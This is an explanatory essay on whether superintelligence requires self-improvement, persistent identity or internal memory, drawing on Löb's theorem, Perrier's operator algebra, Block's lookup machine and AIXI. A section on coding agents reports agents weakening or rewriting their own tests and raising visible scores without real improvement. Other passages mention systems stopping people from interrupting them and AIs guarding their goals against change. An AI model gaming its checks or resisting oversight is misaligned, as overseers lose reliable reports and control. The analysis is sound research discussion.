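People, tools or other AI systems could carry out any of the six steps. Users can complain about the dates, an engineer can document the harness, another AI can write the repair, a test program can check it and a company can install it. The agent ends up just as good at dates as if it had done all this itself. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes that every report of self-improvement give one number for what the system amplified and another for what it imported from outside. If developers do all six steps, as in ordinary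 software development, the system has imported everything.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system needs a description of itself. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build ones at least as complex as themselves. His design included a tape describing the whole machine. The machine follows the tape to build a new machine, then gives it a copy of the tape.

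A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, works in much the same way. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang and colleagues apply this to a transformation with three parts: $f_T$ simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the simulation, and $M$ modifies the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem then gives a program $\omega$ with

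$$\varphi_{\omega} \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))},$$

where $\varphi_\omega$ is the function that $\omega$ computes and $\simeq$ means that two programs always give the same outputs. They interpret $\omega$ as a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself.

The introspection threshold is the conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of architecture. The proven result is narrower. A finite program that can write anything it chooses to any part of itself must contain a complete description of its working part and an interpreter that can read the description. The proof assumes that the program gets none of its code from outside and that it computes its changes rather than undergoing random ones. An outside reward can replace the evaluator but not the program's access to its own code.

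Zhang and colleagues review other people's studies of language models, which disagree about whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, models had no such advantage in predicting their own judgements of grammar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They also note that a large model's weights are far too big to fit in its context, so it couldn't read them all at once.

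The theorem doesn't apply to most coding agents, because they can read the files of their own harness through the operating system, which Zhang and colleagues count as outside help.

The architecture also doesn't require self-knowledge in any ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with this architecture can eventually turn into any other program. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through every possible string of text in order. Such a program passes the threshold, but it understands nothing about itself and improves only by luck. Zhang and colleagues agree that passing the threshold doesn't guarantee improvement.

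A system also doesn't need a description of itself to design a different kind of successor. People have built programs that beat them at chess and Go without knowing how their own brains play either game. An AI system could similarly use textbooks and experiments to design a better system.

Yampolskiy has the opposite worry, that no system can understand itself well enough to improve itself. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a more intelligent system may be even harder to understand. A complete model of the system would also fill all its memory, and would have to contain a model of the model, and so on. He calls this limit the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

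Zhang and colleagues avoid the endless series of models by stopping the simulation after $T$ steps. A programmer would avoid it more simply, since repairing the date tool requires understanding only that tool. A more practical difficulty is that every repair makes the system's description out of date. *MetaRSI / RSI2* treats redescribing the system as the main limit on how fast the system can improve.

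### Does it take human concepts?

Jilk (2017) argues in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion requires a faculty for concepts and language much like the human one. In Jilk's account, each system in the series must aim to build a more intelligent successor, be able to do so without human help, and be able to stop people from interrupting the process.

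The faculty connects words with overlapping memories of what a mind has perceived and done. For example, the sight of a bank may bring to mind the word "bank", then the word "mortgage", then a plan to move money before the next payment. The connections also run from words to memories, and they let a mind try out actions in imagination.

Jilk's main argument is that a system needs a human-like faculty for concepts and language to use human knowledge, most of which is in words, diagrams and tools. Without it, a system might copy the speed of light from a physics book, but it wouldn't know what light was, how to recognise it or how to use the instruments that measure it. It would have to rediscover much of physics before it could design better computer chips. People took about 100,000 years to get that far, and Jilk expects a machine to be quicker, but not quick enough for an intelligence explosion.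 Such a system would also be easy to stop, because it couldn't understand people's plans or recognise their tricks.

This argument shows that a self-sufficient system needs to use human knowledge, but not that it has to use it as people do. Jilk wrote in 2017 that no AI had the faculty, and that deep learning lacked important parts of it. Language models now use a great deal of written knowledge, including knowledge of how to build AI, although they learned much of it from text and lack people's physical experience of the world. They may have enough of the faculty, or using human knowledge may require less than Jilk thought.

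The requirement also depends on the word "uncontrolled", because engineers who are willing to help can supply the concepts. A program can search for better chip layouts without knowing what light is, if someone who does know gives it the right measurements. Jilk also allows the faculty to be a separate module that the rest of the system consults. The claim is limited to explosions, and Jilk doesn't argue that a superintelligence people created directly would need the faculty.

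### Predicting what a change will do

Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, make a broader claim. They argue that superintelligence depends on the ability to build internal simulations of possible worlds, revise them and act on them. This ability has three parts:

- Abstract prediction runs a simplified model of a situation forward, so that the system can compare possible actions before taking any.
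- Compressed long-term memory turns experience into reusable concepts instead of storing every detail.
- Active learning chooses actions whose results will improve the model.

Yuan and Chua think a general intelligence needs prediction, memory and active learning. Without memory, its predictions become unstable and drift away from reality. A system that has memory but can't predict is only a database. They use the term "an inert oracle" for a system that has both but doesn't actively learn.

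They also distinguish predicting what will happen next from predicting what will happen if the system intervenes. The system needs to know $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t))$ as well as $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$, where $z_t is its estimate of the situation and $a_t$ is an action. For example, a coding agent can reasonably expect a program that passes its tests to work, because such programs usually do. But if the agent deletes the tests that fail, the program will pass without being any better. An agent that confuses the two kinds of prediction might conclude that deleting tests repairs programs.

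Yuan and Chua propose three tests but don't run them. The apple test checks whether a system expects a dropped apple to fall and can extend that expectation to objects it has never seen. The game test checks whether the system can work out the rules of a new game by playing. In the false-belief test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the system has to predict that the owner will look in the old place.

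Young children can pass simple versions of all three, so even if these abilities are necessary for superintelligence, they wouldn't distinguish it from ordinary human intelligence. The argument that they are necessary is also weak, because it relies largely on how people learn, and a machine might learn differently.

Other people could do the active learning. If an oracle said which experiment would be most informative, laboratory staff could run it and report the result. An oracle that answered every question better than any expert would come close to meeting Good's definition, even if it never chose a question for itself. (Whether notes outside the model can do the job of long-term memory is a further question.)

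### A coding agent improves its own tests

Of the six steps, testing is where a mistake does the most harm, because a bad test can make the agent keep changes that damage it. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen. They had a language model write revisions to the harness of mini-swe-agent, a coding agent. Of the 470 revisions they kept for the study, 217 changed the harness's behaviour in ways the researchers had based on likely mistakes, and the other 253 did not change its behaviour.

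The tests that came with the harness rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. For the part that reads the model's typed commands, they rejected one in 25. Cheng and colleagues then used a language model to search for better tests, judging each set by how much of the code it ran and how many small, deliberate errors it detected. The new tests rejected 59.9% of the behaviour-changing revisions and wrongly rejected 4% of the others.

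That is a large improvement, but a self-improving agent makes many changes, and later changes build on any mistake the tests miss. If an agent proposes five harmful revisions and the tests have an independent 59.9% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all five is $0.599^5$, or about 8%. The tests also treat the existing behaviour as correct, so they may reject a revision that fixes an old mistake.

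Now suppose the agent can also change the tests. Its program solves ten tasks correctly but takes two minutes on each. The agent decides that testing takes too long and sets a seemingly sensible limit of one minute per task, so every correct but slow solution now counts as a failure. The agent then makes five revisions, each of which lets the program solve one task quickly but stops it from solving another.

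| Revisions accepted | Solved within a minute | Solved slowly | Not solved | Test score | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The new test starts to reward a worse system with the first revision, when the score rises from 0 to 1 but the number of tasks actually solved falls from 10 to 9. These numbers follow a construction by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026). *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that the same thing can happen with any even number of tasks. It can happen without cheating because the test doesn't measure what happens after a minute. The paper's remedy is to check the system occasionally with a longer time limit. This works only if the agent can't shorten that limit too.

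Real agents also raise their test scores without getting better at the tasks the tests are meant to measure. In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly tried to improve code while seeing only some of the evaluations. The visible score improved but performance on the hidden tasks didn't in 73.8% of the optimisations on a set of graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems.

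One way to get better tests is to have a different system write them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, explain that a model that writes both code and tests, and can see its code while writing the tests, drifts towards trivial tests that the code will pass. They instead trained two models with opposing rewards, one for writing code that passed the tests and the other for writing tests that exposed faults in the code. The resulting coding model did as well as or better than one trained on human-written tests. But the test-writing model didn't determine what counted as correct, because Wang and colleagues ran every test against a known solution and replaced any wrong answers.

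Without a known solution, no automatic check is completely reliable. Moser and colleagues prove that no check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They imagine a program that runs the check on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the check accepts it and the right answer if the check rejects it. So the check either accepts a bad program or rejects a good one.

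A strict time limit blocks this trick because the program runs out of time before the check finishes, but it doesn't solve the problem in the table. A Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, accepts no bad changes if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. These are worst cases, and Moser and colleagues stress that they don't rule out self-improvement. The theorem also doesn't cover human reviewers, though they make mistakes too.

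### Feedback from outside

Programming is unusually easy to check. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most other skills are harder to check, so automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects automated AI researchers in an isolated data centre to raise their own test scores without learning to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

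Reed argues that systems get good at what they can practise. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but for most other work it contains descriptions and advice. Negotiations, for example, have no archive comparable to GitHub, the website where programmers keep their code. Reed says a model can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly, because it has learned to produce advice that looks good.

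Reed considers three replies. Better algorithms might learn more from each example, but that doesn't help when there are no examples. Simulations might provide the practice, but their designers would need to know how people would react to a product nobody has offered them yet. Finally, a system might learn on the job, outside the data centre, but Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good enough way of learning without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

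Reed's answer to the last reply is his weakest. Developers have a large supply of varied problems, including unfamiliar games and old scientific data with the later results hidden. A system that learned quickly from all of these might also learn a new trade quickly. But it would still have to learn the trade from the world, so his main point still holds. His conclusion is about how fast superintelligence will arrive and whether an isolated laboratory can produce it. He doesn't think it is impossible.

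A system can get feedback from the world without getting it from people. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes working without human help from working without outside evidence. A robot scientist could run experiments for years without talking to anyone, and the results would still sometimes prove it wrong. The rules of Go provide this correction in self-play, and a proof checker can provide it in mathematics.

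A system that learns only to imitate its own output has no such correction. Its best possible imitation is an exact copy, so nothing in the process favours improvement. In practice it may get worse. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation learns only from $N$ samples of the previous generation's output. The chance that two outputs differ falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. With 100 samples, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations.

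They also ask how much outside evidence would prevent this. In another simple model, a fraction $\alpha_t$ of each update comes from an accurate outside source and the rest from the system itself. The share of the original error that remains after $t$ updates is

$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

If outside evidence makes up 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of successive updates, a tenth of the error remains after nine updates, and the error keeps falling. If the fractions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains. The system comes to rely almost entirely on itself in both cases, but the outside evidence adds up to enough to drive the error towards zero only in the first. For real AI systems, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that nobody knows the minimum rate of outside evidence needed.

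### Is self-improvement a circular requirement?

If only a system with near-superhuman research skill can improve itself, a definition of superintelligence that requires self-improvement is partly circular. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of self-improvement. Fixing a date tool takes ordinary programming skill, but improving in every field without human help may take much more, and nobody knows how much. Yampolskiy guesses that it takes about human-level intelligence, but says that less might be enough. He also notes that people can read their own DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence, which is a reason to think that human level isn't enough.

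Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but it fails because what a system can do now is not the same as what it could do after changing. In the proof, a program can't solve some problem but could modify itself so that it can. The modification then counts as part of the program's way of solving the problem, so the program could have solved it all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn Turkish, since anyone able to learn it would count as already able to speak it.

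Jilk bases the description of the conceptual faculty on psychology to avoid circularity. Defining the faculty as whatever allows a system to use human knowledge and outwit people, and then claiming that an intelligence explosion requires it, would have what Jilk calls "overtones of tautology". But Jilk later calls any system that can sustain an explosion a superintelligence. If explosions require the faculty, then so does superintelligence in this sense. This leaves open whether a machine that surpasses everyone but can't sustain an explosion would need the faculty.

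A definition of superintelligence can't replace performance with self-improvement either, because a change is an improvement only if the system does something better afterwards. Even then, someone has to decide which tasks matter. Yampolskiy, for example, asks how to compare two versions of a program when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

A definition can instead require both superhuman performance and self-improvement, as AAI-5 does. If the machine only has to be able to improve itself, the second requirement may add very little, for the reason Good gave. If it must actually keep improving, the requirement excludes superhuman machines that no longer improve.

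## Can a system that rewrites itself remain the same system?

Any definition that requires a machine to keep improving itself assumes that it remains the same machine throughout. Suppose a coding agent solves 60 of 100 test problems in January. Over the next few months it rewrites its harness twice and trains new weights for itself, and in June it solves 80. If nothing from January is left, the developer could say either that the agent improved or that it built a replacement.

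Many predictions about superintelligence assume that a system remains the same system while its features change. Perrier points out in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that people assume this when they expect a system to keep its goals, deceive its trainers or deserve moral consideration. People identify ordinary software using external records, such as version histories and signed releases. A system that could rewrite the tests used to recognise it might be harder to track.

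### Three operators

Perrier describes a self-changing system with three operators:

- The update operator, $U$, turns the system's present state into its next one.
- The difference operator, $D$, tells the system's features apart.
- The self-representation operator, $R$, produces the system's description of itself.

Self-modification is weak if an update changes only the features recorded in the system's description of itself. It is strong if an update can also change how the system tells features apart or describes itself. For example, suppose an agent has ten tools and calls a tool reliable if it passes nine tests out of ten. Repairing a tool is weak self-modification, and the agent's list of reliable tools may grow from six to seven as a result. Lowering the standard to five tests out of ten is strong self-modification, and the list may grow from six to nine although no tool has changed.

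The main theorem is about whether the order of two operations matters. The commutator $[U,D] = UD - DU$ compares the two orders, where $UD$ means applying $D$ first and then $U$. If it is zero, the order makes no difference, and the operations commute. Perrier proves that if $R$ combines $D$ with operations that commute with $U$, then

$$[U,R] = \sum_j A_j\,[U,D]\,B_j,$$

where the $A_j$ and $B_j$ depend on how $R$ combines them. Every term contains $[U,D]$. So if updating doesn't commute with telling features apart, it generally doesn't commute with self-description either, unless the terms happen to cancel.

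The smallest example has two possible states. $D$ gives the first state the label 1 and the second the label 2, and $U$ switches between them:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad U = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad [U,D] = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

From the first state, labelling and then updating carries the old label, 1, into the second state, while updating and then labelling gives 2. The order also matters for the self-description $R$ if, for example, $R = D^2$, because then $[U,R]$ is three times $[U,D]$. But if $R = D + UDU$, which adds the two labels, $R$ gives 3 in both states and the order makes no difference.

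To find something that stays the same, Perrier looks for a "unifying projector", a matrix $\Pi$ with $\Pi^2 = \Pi$ that picks out the states with some property, such as a characteristic way of behaving. If $\Pi$ commutes with an operation, the operation preserves the property.

In the two-state example, only diagonal matrices commute with $D$, because its two labels differ. The diagonal projectors are zero, the identity, $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. The last two pick out one state each, and $U$ turns each into the other, so neither commutes with $U$. Only zero and the identity remain, and the definition excludes both as trivial, so no non-trivial projector commutes with both operations.

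### The same matrices describe a lamp

Now let the two states be a lamp's "on" and "off", with $D$ as a meter that reads 1 or 2 and $U$ as the switch. The matrices are the same as before. Flipping the switch makes an earlier reading out of date, but we wouldn't say the lamp has become a different lamp. Its two states share the property of being states of this lamp, but the projector that picks out both is the identity matrix, which the definition excludes.

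If we add a third state, "broken", which the meter labels 3 and the switch doesn't affect, the projector $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$ picks out the working lamp. This projector is nontrivial and commutes with both the meter and the switch, which still don't commute with each other.

Perrier's corollary allows for this. It proves that a projector that commutes with $U$ and $D$ must also commute with $[U,D]$, which restricts the possible projectors but doesn't always rule them all out. The paper's conclusion goes further and describes strong self-modification as the regime in which no such projector exists unconditionally. The paper's only algebraic representation of strong self-modification is a non-zero $[U,D]$. If that is enough for strong self-modification, the three-state lamp is a counterexample to the conclusion.

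The lamp also shows that the algebra doesn't fully match the idea behind it. Flipping a switch doesn't change what "on" means, so it is weak self-modification at most, yet $U$ and $D$ don't commute whenever an update changes a label. The theorem establishes the fairly modest result that an old self-description may need revising after a change.

The informal worry is better than the theorem. An agent that has lowered its standard of reliability can't use the new standard to check whether its tools still meet the old one. Either the agent or someone else has to keep a copy of the old standard.

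Existing systems generally keep something fixed. Perrier observes that a Gödel machine keeps the background it uses to prove that a rewrite is beneficial, and that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, keep their benchmarks. Judged by what they keep fixed, these systems fall short of strong self-modification, although the paper also gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of strong self-modification at the level of its policies.

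Some newer designs also change their evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and evaluators develop together. But Liu and colleagues report that the machine checks against ground truth before replacing an evaluator, so it too keeps a fixed standard.

### Does superintelligence require this much change?

Perrier connects strong self-modification to superintelligence through two requirements. Maximal adaptivity leaves no part of the system permanently fixed. Maximal generality means the system keeps many candidate policies and self-models running at once, perhaps across several copies, so no single test identifies it.

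Definitions of superintelligence based on performance require neither recursive self-improvement nor the ability to extend one's own concepts. The finished machine can answer as wide a range of questions as anyone could want without having to run several versions of itself.

Maximal adaptivity also wouldn't make a system's identity uncertain all the time. A maximally adaptive system must be able to change its evaluators, but the theorem is about updates that do change them. A machine that could rewrite its evaluators but didn't for ten years would be no harder to identify during those years than ordinary software.

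### Will the new version want the same things?

A system considering a rewrite may care less about whether the result will be the same system than about what the result will do. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) sets the Ship of Theseus puzzle aside for this reason in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Whether an AI trained a second system or retrained itself, it would want the result to pursue its present goals.

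Salib gives the example of an AI trained to make paper clips that came to value bending metal into the right shape. A more capable version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The new version would make more paper clips, but the original AI would regard it as a failure. Salib argues that many AIs able to improve themselves would therefore refuse to do so until they knew how to pass on their goals. If so, a machine might surpass everyone and still have a good reason not to improve further. A definition of superintelligence that required continued improvement would exclude that machine because it was cautious.

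The AI might try to prove in advance that its successor is safe. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because then it would already be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The AI needs a general argument, such as that its successor will act only on what it can prove, and that whatever the successor can prove is true. The second half of that argument conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

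### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a system of axioms strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ can prove $\varphi$". It seems harmless to let $T$ trust itself, by adding that if it can prove a statement, the statement is true. Löb's theorem shows that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it also proves $\varphi$, whatever $\varphi$ is. In outline:

1. Construct a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ can prove $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Gödel's methods make this possible.
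2. Suppose $T$ can prove $\psi$. Then it can prove "if $T$ can prove $\psi$, then $\varphi$". It can also check its proof of $\psi$, so it can prove that $\psi$ is provable. Putting these together, it can prove $\varphi$.
3. By assumption, $T$ trusts its own proofs of $\varphi$. So if $T$ can prove $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is true. But that is just what $\psi$ states, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $\psi$, it can prove that $\psi$ is provable, and step 3 then gives $\varphi$.

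A consistent system can prove "if this system proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", for example, a system that proves this conditional also proves that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that rewrites itself and has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if there is a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's.

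Now the component suggests that the agent rewrite itself as a new agent with the same design and axioms. To approve this, the agent must show that the new agent's proofs about its own actions will be correct. If the axioms include the assumption that such proofs are correct, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove that every possible action, including disastrous ones, is at least as good as the new default. If the axioms are those of ordinary set theory, the agent can't prove that the new agent's proofs will be correct, so it can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

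One benefit of the obstacle is that it keeps an agent from postponing its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose goal is for a button to get pressed at some point. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it trusts its later self, it can argue that waiting is fine because at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. But at the next step it is in the same position, so it waits again and never presses the button. An agent limited to ordinary set theory can't make the argument for waiting, so it presses the button now.

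### Ways around the obstacle

One partial solution uses a stack of theories. $T_0$ is ordinary set theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that the one before it proves only true things. An agent using $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and can't justify an eighth in this way. Fallenstein discovered a better solution, an endless series of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor that uses the next, but only for certain kinds of statement, such as "for every time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world up to $t$". An agent using this series can justify any number of rewrites.

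Other proposals accept limits. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. Replacing proof with belief doesn't help by itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, but it also offers two logics that avoid it.

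Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the obstacle too. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical machine, so the machine has to reason about a successor even when it doesn't change. It can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove any statement, and might by luck approve the best possible action. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

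A machine can still improve by trial and error, as people do. MIRI accepts that real agents are unlikely to base everything they do on formal proofs, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good enough result. The obstacle limits how certain a machine can be about its successor, which matters to anyone who expects a superintelligence to keep its goals through thousands of rewrites.

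A machine can also prove something narrower than complete trustworthiness. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. For example, a fixed checker might accept a rewrite only with a proof that the agent still couldn't delete its own tests, while the agent could replace everything else.

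### A line of successors

Improvement doesn't require a persisting self. A population of finches can evolve stronger beaks over a thousand years, even though each finch lives only a few years. Similarly, each AI system can build a better one and then be switched off, while someone outside the process measures how much the successive systems have improved.

Many systems that researchers describe as self-modifying actually make altered copies of themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps its agents in an archive, where each parent remains after producing modified "children" and is linked to them. *Dalek* (2026) compares several such designs and finds that they differ in "who changes whom". In one, a program that makes improvements receives its own code as input. In *Hyperagents*, the program that does the tasks and the program that modifies it are parts of one editable whole.

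If a system has two descendants, they can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) proves that if a description of the system's history treats two descendants as interchangeable, no rule based on that description can choose one of them as the true continuation. Any reason to favour one has to come from outside the description. For example, if a company copies the same weights onto servers in Dublin and Oslo, nothing in the weights can single out one copy as the successor, though a contract could name the Dublin copy.

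Looking at an agent's goals and dispositions doesn't break the tie either, because the Dublin and Oslo copies have the same dispositions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) does find this approach more promising than looking for physical continuity, which AI systems have little of.

An outside judge can ignore the tie and measure what each line of descendants achieves. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that a fair comparison gives two improvers the same starting system, resources and tests, then compares their descendants. A strong final agent alone doesn't show which part of the process got better.

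Liu and colleagues report comparing a revised improver with the original in a system called MetaRSI-v1. In the second round, the revised improver raised the score by 7.2 points and the original raised it by 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, although the gains per round shrank for both. The researchers could measure which improver did better in this test without deciding whether the revised one was still the same system.

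In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues find a mismatch between how well coding agents do on benchmarks and how much they can improve through further modifications. An agent with a mediocre score may have better descendants than the current top scorer.

### What this costs the definition

Counting a line of successors as the "self" preserves the idea of self-improvement, but it creates a problem for a definition of superintelligence that depends on it. Only individual members of the line can draft a contract or design a bridge. Suppose the tenth model in a line outperforms every expert, and the developer stops there and freezes it. The line has improved itself nine times, but the tenth model has never improved anything. It isn't superintelligent if the definition requires the model itself to improve. If belonging to a line that improved is enough, the tenth model qualifies,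 even though a process definition was supposed to exclude machines that never change.

The definition also has to specify whether the engineers who choose the tests and discard the failures belong to the line. If they don't, it has to specify how much they can help before the line's improvement is no longer its own.

Chojecki's AAI-5 avoids much of this problem because it gives credit for small revisions. An agent that adds a search index is clearly still the same agent. But after a few thousand revisions, nothing of the original might be left, and its scorers would need a rule for deciding whether it was still the same agent.

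## Can high capability arise without a persistent internal trajectory?

A persistent internal trajectory is a lasting record inside a system that shapes what it does later. Today's language models do expert work without remembering it afterward, and an agent that has revised itself thousands of times may have nothing left of its earlier versions, not even a record of them. Some people think a very strong mind would have to keep something of its earlier versions, because it became strong by building on what it had already done. Whether high capability requires a persistent internal trajectory depends partly on where such a record could be.

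### Where a model's work leaves a trace

Suppose a language model spends a morning trying to prove a theorem by induction and fails. The attempt can leave traces in four places.

| Place | What it holds after the failed proof | How long the trace lasts | Inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way to each output | Intermediate results, including some that never became words | Until the harness clears them, usually by the end of the conversation | Yes |
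| Context | The text of the attempt | Until the conversation ends or runs out of room | No, it is the model's input |
| External memory | A note, such as "induction fails at the third case" | Until someone deletes it | No |
| Weights | Perhaps a weaker tendency to try induction, if someone trains the model on the attempt | Until later training overwrites it | Yes |

The claim that a highly capable mind needs a persistent internal trajectory could mean several things. If it means that some history must have shaped the mind, every trained network qualifies, because training produced its weights. If it means that the mind must be able to consult its earlier work, a notebook might be enough. If it means that the mind must keep changing internally while it works, no model with frozen weights qualifies, however good its notes are, because only a change to the weights is both lasting and inside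 the model.

### A machine that looks everything up

The simplest machine that never changes inside looks up its answers in a list. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined programmers who write down every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a person types something, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

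Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

If Block is right, a performance definition of superintelligence would count a long enough list of superhuman answers as superintelligent, even though the list never thinks. But this gives little support to the process definitions that require self-improvement or self-extension, because Block rules out one inner process without requiring any other in particular. He suspects that his machine lacks a "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he doesn't try to define it. A machine could have a great deal of that richness without ever rewriting itself.

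The list would also be enormous. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. With a hundred sentences in an hour, that makes $10^{1500}$ conversations. A list that reproduced a language model would be longer still. Suppose the model distinguishes 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has 1,000 positions in its context. The number of ways to fill the context is

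$$50{,}000^{1000} = 10^{1000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, and each extra input position would make the list 50,000 times longer. Yet a network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) weights can calculate an output for any of these inputs.

*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argues that no machine could pass the Turing test just by memorising answers. In that test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Block replies to objections that his machine would be too large by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what "intelligence" means.

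Block's machine shows that sensible behaviour over a limited time doesn't logically require any inner change. The machine still needs the conversation so far as its input, because a list indexed only by the latest sentence would contain no good answer to "Why did you say that?" Since nobody can store all the answers, a real machine has to compute most of them. Whether it could keep doing that well for years without changing inside is a further question.

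### An agent with a perfect record

High capability could arise without a persistent internal trajectory if computing power were unlimited. For example, *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) explains that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, calculates every action from the complete history of its actions and perceptions, using the same equations each time.

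*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its perceptions and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler programs count for more. It drops programs that are inconsistent with the history, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs.

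Suppose AIXI is watching a signal light, and only three programs are possible. "Always red" is 3 bits long, "alternate red and green" is 5, and "red twice, then green forever" is 6. Their starting weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which give the following probabilities.

| Lights seen so far | Always red | Alternating, red first | Red twice, then green |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Red, red | 89% | 0% | 11% |
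| Red, red, green | 0% | 0% | 100% |

AIXI now expects green forever because its history has grown, although its equations haven't changed. It works like a model with an unlimited context and no need to update its weights. If someone erased the history, its expectations would return to those in the first row of the table.

Genewein and colleagues describe a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. So the most intelligent possible agent, by this measure, keeps a complete record and never changes its program.

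Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that a program can approximate a slightly less demanding version. The program keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

AIXI needs a record of past events but not of its earlier reasoning, because it can work out everything that follows from the evidence each time it acts. A machine with limited computing power has to either store the results of its reasoning, in notes or in its weights, or repeat the work.

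### Superhuman services without a lasting agent

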